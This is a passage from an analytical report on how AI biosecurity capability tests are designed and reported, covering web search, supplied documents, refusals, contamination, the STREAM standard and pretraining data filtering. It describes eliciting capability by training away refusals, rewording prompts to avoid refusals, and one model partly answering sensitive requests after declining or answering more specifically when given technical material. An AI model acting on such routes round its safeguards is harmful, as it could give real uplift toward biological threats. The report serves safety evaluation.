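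OpenAI ran four biology tests. One consisted of multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, some of which might require tracking down a paper's authors to answer. Another required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The other two, ProtocolQA and the new TroubleshootingBench, required short answers about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure.

The worst-case model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology. The worst-case gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but mostly by small margins. It was about level with the Chinese model Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and only slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. It clearly beat the other open-weight models only on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss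 had also clearly beaten them before the extra training. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and OpenAI released it.

It's hard to tell how much of this was due to search, because the researchers credit most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the model no longer refusing, without estimating the two effects separately. Refusals alone gave the released model a score of zero on the long written answers.

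OpenAI also didn't retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so their scores understate what an attacker could get out of them. As a rough substitute, the researchers tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to be DeepSeek R1 with browsing added. The result gives some idea of how search affects a rival model's performance, but only if the product did run on R1.

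### One rival, with and without search

SecureBio made the comparison more directly. It ran four of its own question sets on gpt-oss and o3, and on DeepSeek R1-0528 both with and without browsing. On average, the worst-case gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing.

The browsing condition matters because OpenAI wanted to know what its release would add to models that people could already download. In a made-up example, the new model scores 50% with search, and an existing model scores 40% without search and 46% with it. The release adds 4 points, because anyone could have connected the existing model to a search engine. Using the existing model's closed-book score as the baseline would overstate the gain as 10 points.

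Even the gap of 3 to 5 points probably overstates gpt-oss's relative capability, and therefore its danger, a little. OpenAI had trained its model to browse and had given it extra biology training, while DeepSeek's model had no such preparation. SecureBio also finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the comparison leaves out two of the strongest open-weight models of that summer.

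### Keeping the answers out of reach

Unlike in a closed-book test, a model with web search may be able to look up the answers. In ProtocolQA, a model with a browser could find the original protocol and compare it with the altered one, so Wallace and colleagues blocked certain sources, including a large public library of protocols.

The block was necessary to test whether the model can diagnose a mistake. But a real user wouldn't have a blocklist and, as Ho and Berg noted, could look up the correct protocol.

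TroubleshootingBench mostly avoids the dilemma. Biologists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used and that weren't online, then described what would happen if someone got a particular step wrong. The model can search for background, but the answers aren't online. This kind of test takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI collected more than 100 protocols, kept 52, and had 12 other experts answer one question on each to set a human baseline. With only 52 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the test can't detect a small benefit from search.

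In the same study, search rarely helped with cybersecurity tasks. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers blocked every site they could find with published solutions, along with pages that contained the hidden text and most pages that named the challenge. With these pages blocked, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

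Blocking the most useful pages must have contributed to that. But the researchers also found that most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early, which web pages would not have fixed. More capable agents may well search more and benefit more from it. In AISI's cyber tests, agents used the internet enough that the institute had to tighten their access.

OpenAI also tested its models in simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps. Every model scored zero without hints, which are material chosen by the evaluator. Adding hints made the test informative, much as giving everyone the right diagnosis would in the espresso machine trial.

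### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the test that appears most often in these reports. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as growing tissue cultures and diagnosing failed experiments, and many include images. It focuses on methods that someone could misuse but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

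The expert virologists' average of 22.1%, even with internet access, sounds very low for people answering questions in their own specialties, but the scoring is strict. Each question has several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, someone guessing true or false at random would get the whole question right about 3% of the time. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would score

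0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

which is about the experts' average. A score of 58% would correspond to getting each statement right about 90% of the time. The real questions don't all have to fit this pattern, but it gives a better sense of the gap between models and experts than the raw scores do.

Models' lead over the experts has grown since mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% in November 2025, according to Anthropic. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model reached 58%.

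These scores don't all come from the same kind of test, though. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 search and research tools in its knowledge tests, which presumably include VCT. SecureBio classes VCT as a "static" test of what a model knows and mentions tools only for its separate agent tasks. The human experts could go online, so it is fairer to compare them with a model that has search. Beating them without search is more impressive, but that score doesn't show how well the model would do in actual use.

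SecureBio wrote the VCT questions to be hard to answer by searching the web, so VCT is a poor test of how much documents can help. Documents will tend to make little difference to scores because the answers are hard to find in any document.

Small differences in VCT scores also need careful interpretation. Anthropic recently updated its version of the test to handle newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't regard these score changes as meaningful, and they probably aren't, but they are about as large as the gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek in SecureBio's comparison. Measuring the effect of search therefore requires holding everything else fixed, including the software that runs the test.

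### Search in the system cards

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany a new model. One card can include both open-book and closed-book tests. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 search on knowledge questions and specialist biology software on longer agent tasks. It provided neither on LAB-Bench, the benchmark that includes ProtocolQA, although the model could crop images to look at part of a figure. The prompts for three of the four LAB-Bench tasks included ten worked examples, but those tests were still closed-book.

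Anthropic and OpenAI used different versions of ProtocolQA. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the multiple-choice version without search, and it scored 90.7%. OpenAI rewrote the questions to require short answers and let some models browse. OpenAI's bar for expert performance is 54%, but because the tests differ, Opus 4.5's higher score doesn't show that it is far better than experts at fixing protocols.

By September 2026, web search was a normal part of Anthropic's human-run tests. The experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 (tried to get dangerous help from it) generally used a version with web search, research tools and no trained refusals. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. This scale addresses the objection that people could read the documents themselves, because a model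 that only repeats what is easy to find scores 0.

The biology experts' median score was 2, which means specific help that saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so an average of their scores would mean little.

The experts' comments are more relevant to open-book use. They found the model very reliable for reviewing literature, and it almost never invented a citation. But Anthropic reports that it occasionally misrepresented a paper's findings, and that catching this took familiarity with the field. A novice who relied on the model to read papers would be unlikely to notice. A test that checks only whether the model found the right paper wouldn't detect these errors either.

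Later models seem to have similar trouble. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across the company's biology and chemistry tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at supporting literature reviews but sometimes cited work that was only shallowly relevant to the problem.

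Government testers have also examined these models, but the published accounts can give very little detail. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) red-teamed Opus 4.5 within one week, testing whether it could suggest accurate protocols and creative ideas for biological threats. Anthropic's two-sentence description of the exercise doesn't cover what the testers gave the model to read.

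### Agents with tools

SecureBio's agent tasks give models tools beyond search. ABC-Bench, a set of three biosecurity tasks, let GPT-5.5 write and run programs and use standard biology software. The model did better than the median human expert. ABLE, a set of nine protein design tasks, also let it search the web and run specialized biological AI models.

Refusals made the ABLE results hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 refused in most runs on most of the tasks, and sometimes completed part of a request after declining it. In one task, every run contained a refusal, yet many of the answers still met a good number of the criteria, partly because the model had used web searches to research a supposedly safer alternative. Scoring every refusal as zero would underestimate how much information the model provided, but excluding runs with refusals would leave very few to analyze.

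Tools can also make it unclear what a score measures. A model that does well on ABLE may know a lot of biology, or it may be good at finding and running software that does the difficult part. Both abilities matter for misuse, but they have different implications for data filtering, because removing papers from the training data doesn't affect the software.

### Material chosen by the evaluator

In two of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the evaluators varied the material themselves. Anthropic ran both with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology firm, using unpublished data that the model couldn't have seen in training.

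In the first, the model gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score, but isn't told what the score means. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field. In a second condition, Anthropic also gave the model eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, with their results, and asked it to improve on them.

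Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the reports than without them. Earlier models had improved on all but one. This suggests that models can learn from a record of past work, but some of the gain may have come from the extra time, because the condition with reports also allowed 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and twice as much text. A third condition with the extra time and no reports would have separated the two effects. The human scores don't help separate them, because the people didn't get any reports.

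The reports are also unusual as open-book material because they describe attempts at exactly the same problem, which makes them much closer to what the user needs than a published paper would normally be. They resemble a laboratory's own notebooks, which would be available to a research team but not to a novice.

The second test has a cleaner design because only the material given to the model changed between conditions. The time limit and computing power stayed the same, and the model never had internet access. It had to predict which altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still assemble properly, using a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. In one condition, the model had to rely on its own reasoning, and in another it could use an existing AI model of proteins. In the other three, it got a collection of protein sequences and had to train its own model.

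Mythos 5.1 scored higher than every other model tested when it had only its own knowledge, and when it had a large general collection of proteins. When the collection included data on a related but different variety of the virus, which could mislead a model that accepted it uncritically, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5. The ranking of the two models therefore depended on the material the evaluators supplied, and a test with only one kind of material would not have shown this.

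Both tests gave the model data or records of earlier attempts, but neither gave it a scientific paper to read. Anthropic also did not use the extra material to set its benchmark for a notable result. In the shell test, that benchmark applies when the model has only its own knowledge.

A newer OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, gives the model some context. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of the test, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished, the model can't recall them or find them by searching, which is good for an open-book test. However, with only 21 results, the test can detect only large differences.

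OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), for a life sciences model, still lists the older tests ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology troubleshooting test alongside newer prediction tasks. Questions in ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench include the written procedure and would make no sense without it, so there is no closed-book version to compare.

Evaluators supply material more freely in conversation. Three of SecureBio's experts spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In one exchange, an expert described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real, unpublished study. The experts also found that one version gave more specific answers to a sensitive design question when the prompt already contained relevant technical material. Supplying material can therefore change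 how readily a model gives sensitive details, as well as what it is able to do. Such conversations can reveal these effects but can't show how common the effects are.

The table covers tests whose designs are described in this section, plus O'Brien and colleagues' abstract test for comparison.

| Evaluator | Test | What the model has | Human baseline | Both scores reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
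| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Questions about biology abstracts | Nothing, or the abstract | None | Yes |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | Four biology tests of the worst-case gpt-oss | Web search, with some sites blocked | Experts | Not for search alone |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated computer networks | Programming tools, with or without hints | None | Yes, for hints |
| SecureBio for OpenAI, 2025 | Four question sets, on DeepSeek R1-0528 | Nothing, or web search | Experts | Yes |
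| Anthropic, 2025 | VCT | Search and research tools | Experts | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 | LAB-Bench | No search, but a cropping tool for figures | Yes | No |
| SecureBio, 2026 | VCT and three other question sets | The question, with no tools listed | Experts | No |
| SecureBio, 2026 | ABC-Bench | Programming tools and biology software | Experts | No |
| SecureBio, 2026 | ABLE | Web search, programming tools and biological AI models | Experts, on three of nine tasks | No |
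| Anthropic, 2026 | Expert red teaming | Web search and research tools | None | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | RNA design | Data and programming tools, with or without eight earlier reports | 57 people, without the reports | Yes, but with unequal time |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Virus shell prediction | Programming tools, with or without a protein model or sequence collections | None | Yes |

Only O'Brien and colleagues reported how models performed both with and without scientific text, and each text they supplied was a single abstract. None of these tests gives a model a folder of full papers.

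### What the companies' thresholds imply

The companies' thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, and mostly leave the choice of test material to the evaluators. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as quoted by Wallace and colleagues, requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" in creating known threats. Novices can already search the web, so a fair test of this threshold has to allow web search for both the people with the model and those without it.

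In July 2025, OpenAI applied the High rating to ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a system that could browse the web, run code and read a user's files from services such as Google Drive. OpenAI had put o3, a model from the same family, below the High threshold. The agent was also a new model, so its tools may not explain the different rating. Still, the product OpenAI assessed included search and access to the user's documents, as it would in ordinary use.

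Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic recently changed the second threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

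A closed-book test is an especially poor fit for CB-2. A well-resourced team would already have the literature, its own data and the records of its failed experiments, but would lack the judgment to use them. Anthropic's explanation of why Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and misreadings of the literature, rather than missing facts. Its evidence came largely from experts working with a model that could search.

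For CB-1, the value of an open-book comparison depends on how close the model is to the threshold. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model and applies the matching safeguards, so showing that it does even better with documents probably wouldn't change that decision. Anthropic also says it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place. The comparison is more useful for a model that looks safe without documents, particularly if its developer is considering publishing the weights.

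### What the codes ask for

Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for regulations that apply to its models, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic uses the same capability thresholds in this framework as in its safety policy, so one set of tests serves both.

Companies can use the voluntary EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, as published in July 2025, describes how to test in more detail than the companies' thresholds do. Under the chapter, developers should bring out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and test the model under the conditions in which they expect people to use it, including its access to tools. A developer that sells a chatbot with web search would have trouble defending a test without it.

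The same reasoning ought to cover documents, since users attach those too. But somebody has to choose the documents, whereas a developer can switch on its product's existing search tool. Aycock and colleagues' experiments with the Kalamang grammar show how much that choice of documents can matter. Two developers could both follow the code and get very different results because one attached a textbook and the other a set of worked examples.

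## How are open-book results measured, and how is hazardous material handled?

Even when two developers attach the same documents, their scores can be misleading. A model may gain marks by guessing cleverly or lose them by refusing to answer, and a model with web search may find the answer key. Evaluators can correct for several of these errors, but outsiders can check the corrections only if they know how the test worked. Evaluators keep many of those details secret because the questions, or good answers to them, could be dangerous.

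### Clues in the answer options

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The correct option is often longer, probably because question writers add qualifications to make sure it is true.

To find questions whose answers can be guessed from the options alone, the researchers showed three language models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20 (1,273 × 0.25³). The researchers set aside these "shortcut" questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

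A model that had memorized WMDP could also do well without seeing the question. But the training data for Llama 3.3, the best of the three, reportedly ends in December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

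The strongly filtered model got nearly half the shortcut questions right, so its score on the full benchmark overstates its knowledge. The published figures imply that the three guessing models would score only about 34%, 29% and 27% on the robust set without seeing the questions. These scores are low partly because the same models were used to choose which questions to remove, and a different model might still find clues in the rest.

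The correction may also discard some evidence of real knowledge. Strong filtering lowered the model's score by 24 points on the shortcut questions but only about 9 on the robust ones. If the shortcut questions tested only guessing skill, removing biology papers from the training data shouldn't have lowered the score so much. In some shortcut questions, the correct option is probably a true statement that a knowledgeable model can recognize without seeing the question.

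The cloze test avoids this problem because the model never sees the four options together. To adjust for an answer's length, the researchers average over its tokens:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to each of the *n* tokens in the answer. Dividing by *n* stops long answers from losing just because they are long. For example, a four-token answer with a probability of 0.5 for each token has a total probability of about 6%, and an eight-token answer with 0.6 for each token has less than 2%. Per token, though, the model finds the longer answer more likely, so the longer answer wins.

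Some questions make no sense in the cloze format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to identify 197 such questions and kept the other 1,076 questions. Those 1,076 must include at least 208 of the shortcut questions, so the robust and cloze scores come from different sets of questions. Either set can be used to compare two models, but one model's robust score can't be fairly compared with its cloze score.

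In the same study's open-book test, the filtered models' near-chance scores without the abstracts suggest that the options alone gave them little help.

### Refusals

A refusal often scores zero, just like a wrong answer, so a low score can reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. In SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, the scoring rule changes which model ranks higher. On a test of rare expert knowledge, the older GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2% on the rest. If refusals counted as zero for both models, GPT-5.4's score would fall to about 48%, below GPT-5.5's.

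Leaving refusals out causes a different problem, because the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a SecureBio test on high-risk human pathogens but did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right. It has correctly answered 7% of the whole test, but if it could also have answered every question it refused, the true figure would be 97%. SecureBio puts a warning sign beside results like this on its chart, and for one set of agent tasks it plots scores both with and without refusals.

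Attaching a paper on a hazardous subject could also make a model refuse more often or, as SecureBio's experts saw in conversation, answer more specifically. An open-book gain may therefore partly reflect a change in the model's willingness to answer. Evaluators can test a version of the model without trained refusals, but removing the refusals can damage the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites two tests in an OpenAI report where the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them.

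### Finding the test online

A model may have seen a test's questions during training, and one with web search may find them online while taking the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks through web search in six sets of medical questions. On an old and widely copied set of exam questions, web search raised one agent's score from 72.5% to 87.3%. But the agent had found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online, and it got almost all of those right.

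Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. The estimate is rough because they compared questions that leaked with questions that didn't and assumed both were equally hard. On the exam questions, the agent scored 61.7% when it found the question's wording or source without the answer, and 84.4% when it found only links related to the test. This is probably because the agent searched longer when a question was hard and so was more likely to find where it came from. Their automatic detector also missed about one in six leaked answers in a sample that people had checked.

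Some researchers count it as contamination even when an agent finds only the article a question was based on. By that definition, O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test was contaminated by design, because they supplied the source abstract with every question. The scores may therefore mostly measure reading comprehension.

Leaks from training are harder to detect. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), models with no tools answered up to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a difficult test of web research. Some models may have memorized the test, but a model with broad knowledge can also work out many answers, so a high closed-book score doesn't prove a leak. The researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people found the two tests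 about equally demanding.

### Scores that no longer separate models

OpenAI's report on o3 used an early, easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, with one correct option per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on its recommended version, where a model must pick out every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had apparently hidden a real improvement, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference in results.

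A score of 59% could be close to a test's practical ceiling, which can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues cite a study in which models' scores on WMDP's biology questions leveled off in this way. Models reach the ceiling sooner on open-book tests because the document makes the questions easier. If a filtered and an unfiltered model both get nearly everything right with an abstract, the test can't show which would cope better with a difficult paper.

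Published margins of error can also make small differences look more certain than they are. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the 322-question virology test as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, from at least ten runs. A margin this small presumably covers only the variation between runs. A different set of 322 similar questions could easily produce a score several points higher or lower.

### What the closed-book score adds

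A closed-book score shows how much of an open-book score a model could have earned from memory, as in Xia's example. Comparing the two tests question by question shows more. These results for 100 questions are invented:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong without documents | 35 | 20 |

The model's score rises 30 points, from 45 to 75. The two totals alone don't show that the documents help with 35 questions and hurt with five. For the 40 questions the model gets right with and without the documents, nobody can tell whether it used the documents when it had them or relied on memory.

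Comparing the two conditions also doesn't show why the documents helped. They may have supplied a missing fact, helped the model retrieve something it had partly learned, or just shared some words with the correct option. Adding a third condition, with documents that don't contain the answer, can help narrow this down.

*LiveBrowseComp* describes such an experiment. The researchers let six models search a fixed library from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. Each model had four attempts at each question and got credit if any was right. On average, the models scored 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with the stripped library. The model that scored best with no tools, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, although ordinary search had raised its score by 28.5 points.

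The stripped library was harsher than a normal search because it included documents that looked relevant but didn't support the answer. Still, the experiment shows how strongly a result can depend on who chose the documents, so a low open-book score may reflect poorly chosen documents as much as a weak model.

In the search records, more than half of the models' queries started from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found. When the four models checked for this found supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. A filtered model would have fewer good guesses to start from, so it might search much worse than an unfiltered model even if it could read a supplied page equally well. Comparing scores with and without a supplied abstract wouldn't detect that difference in search ability.

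### Limiting who sees the material

WMDP uses proxy questions so that the test could be published safely. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues that proxies can mislead. There may be less public laboratory information about a dangerous organism than about a harmless one, but more about its history as a weapon, so a model could do better or worse on the real subject than on the proxy. Li and colleagues compared the proxy questions with 122 private ones and found little difference, but only for one small model.

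Ackerman and colleagues' benchmark has 1,010 open-ended prompts and refers to real threats. To limit the danger, it comes without reference answers, so experts have to judge every response. In a trial run, the team chose 15 graders for their knowledge of microbiology, biosecurity or covert operations. Most responses came from prompts the team had reworded to reduce refusals, and the team removed the remaining refusals, about 8% of prompts, before grading. It also withheld the name of the open model it tested, because the model refused so seldom that naming it might have attracted people who would misuse it. As a result, nobody outside the team can repeat the test on the same model.

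Automated grading would reduce the number of people who need to read hazardous answers. In early checks by RAND researchers, an AI grader seemed to match human experts, but *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls for a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

Test authors also control access to source material. Anyone can read WMDP's questions, but researchers must apply for the collection of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for their open-book test. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that distributes the virology test, sets out general rules for private test sets in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025).

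| Who should see it | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main results and limitations, with an example question (redacted if necessary) |
| Trusted experts, companies and agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
| The developer, plus evaluators or agencies that need it | Specific weaknesses in the model, private test sets and details of relevant training data |

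The tiers can change with the results. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than its overall risk level. Withholding the details is sensible for security, but it means outsiders learn less about the more worrying models.

The experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish enhancements such as extra training or supporting software. Many thought they should, but the Forum found too little agreement and suggested that developers might share only general principles with the public, such as that the model used tools. For an open-book test, a reader could then know that the model had a search tool or a folder of papers, but not what the folder contained.

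### What outsiders cannot check

Reed and colleagues give the example of 33 private questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers can't judge what a high score means because they can't tell whether the questions require simple facts or reasoning and planning. Open-book results are even harder to interpret if the documents are also private. The same score could reflect good reading comprehension if the documents state the answers, or expert problem-solving if they don't.

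One partial remedy is to show the secret details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish its confirmation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, also mentions cryptographic commitments, in which a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its test before running it. The fingerprint would let an inspector with access confirm later that nobody had changed the questions, but it wouldn't show whether the questions were good.

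Outside evaluators can also publish their own findings. SecureBio says in its principles for model assessments that it has released reports independently of developers and will continue to do so "when necessary and helpful". Its report on GPT-5.5 is one of these.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. Several of the criteria address the errors described above.

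| Subject | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|
| Test format | The number and type of questions, the scoring, and any change from the recommended version |
| Example | At least one question and answer, redacted if necessary |
| Refusals | Which safeguards were active, any attempts to get around them, and how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation (efforts to bring out a model's full ability) | Prompting, sampling, supporting software, and whether the model had tools such as web search |
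| Other conditions | Results with, for example, different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the developer didn't test any |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error and the number of runs |
| Human comparison | Who took part, how they scored, how long they had and what resources they could use |

To get full marks on elicitation under STREAM, a developer must describe its methods in detail and give the limits on time or text. The sample answer for this criterion includes live access to scientific databases, so STREAM allows open-book setups, but it doesn't require them. A developer that ran only a closed-book test can get full marks for "other conditions" by explaining why it ran no others.

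STREAM is a standard for judging how a test is reported rather than the test itself, so a clear report of a poor test can score well. STREAM warns against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. Developers may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, checked three reports from spring 2025 against its criteria. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. Also counting partly met criteria, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. Seven of the criteria were not even partly met for any test in any of the reports. These included giving an example question, describing elicitation in enough detail and stating what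 results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The companies couldn't have followed STREAM, because it came out after their reports. Reed and colleagues had chosen three of the more detailed reports available, and other developers published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers seven companies, lists no chemical or biological testing for DeepSeek's R1.

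SecureBio's 2026 report on GPT-5.5 includes much of what the 2025 reports lacked. It gives refusal rates, the number of runs and the tools available in the agent tasks, and describes how human experts compared with the model. But like most such reports, it doesn't compare scores with and without web search.

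## How much protection does data filtering still give?

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning how to help with certain tasks, so that it can't help even if someone trains away its refusals. When O'Brien announced the 2025 study of filtered models, he said that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb probably won't be much use to a bomber, even if it never refuses. His co-author Stephen Casper of AISI made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts to train it further.

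The argument for data filtering holds only if the filter removes the knowledge, the model can't work it out from what it still knows, and nobody supplies it again. A user can supply it by attaching the right document, which takes far less effort than retraining the model.

A rough formula shows what the remaining protection depends on:

protection = *f* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

Here *f* is the share of the model's harmful help that filtering removes when there are no documents, *d* is the share of misuse attempts in which the model gets a relevant document, and *r* is the share of the lost help that the document restores. Suppose *f* is 0.9. If nobody has documents, the filter removes 90% of the help. If half the attempts involve a document that restores all the lost help, the filter removes 45%. If the model can search the web and always finds such a document, the filter removes nothing. If every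 attempt involves a document but it restores only half of the lost help, the filter removes 45%.

Most filtering experiments estimate only *f*. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts suggests that *r* is close to 1 for small models and easy questions, but no good estimate exists for large models with difficult papers. Web search raises *d*, because the user no longer has to find the document.

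### Anthropic's filter

A week after O'Brien and colleagues released their study, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of training examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing would score 25%.

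Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if only the points above chance count:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%. Chen and colleagues also chose this filter setting after comparing several, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. At that setting, they found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

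Even the unfiltered model knew little about the subject. If both models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well the same filter would work on a model that had mastered the subject.

The choice of test partly explains why a reduction of a third looks much weaker than O'Brien and colleagues' results. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, their strong filter removed about 46% of the above-chance score. Their filtered models fell to chance only on the cloze test, and Chen and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions.

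In one attempt to improve the filter, Anthropic added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check, but this slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions instead of lowering it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been the best of the classifiers at sorting harmful test documents from harmless ones, but Chen and colleagues suspect that those documents, which Claude had written, were too different from real web pages. If so, a developer can't tell how good a filter is from its score on labeled examples, and may have to train a model to find out.

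Chen and colleagues left it to later work to determine how much of the lost capability would return with further training and how much would return through the prompt.

### Half the biology data

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was more discouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related text and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of the cut, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models had similar scores on general tests of science and mathematics. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. They should have been lower if the cut had worked.

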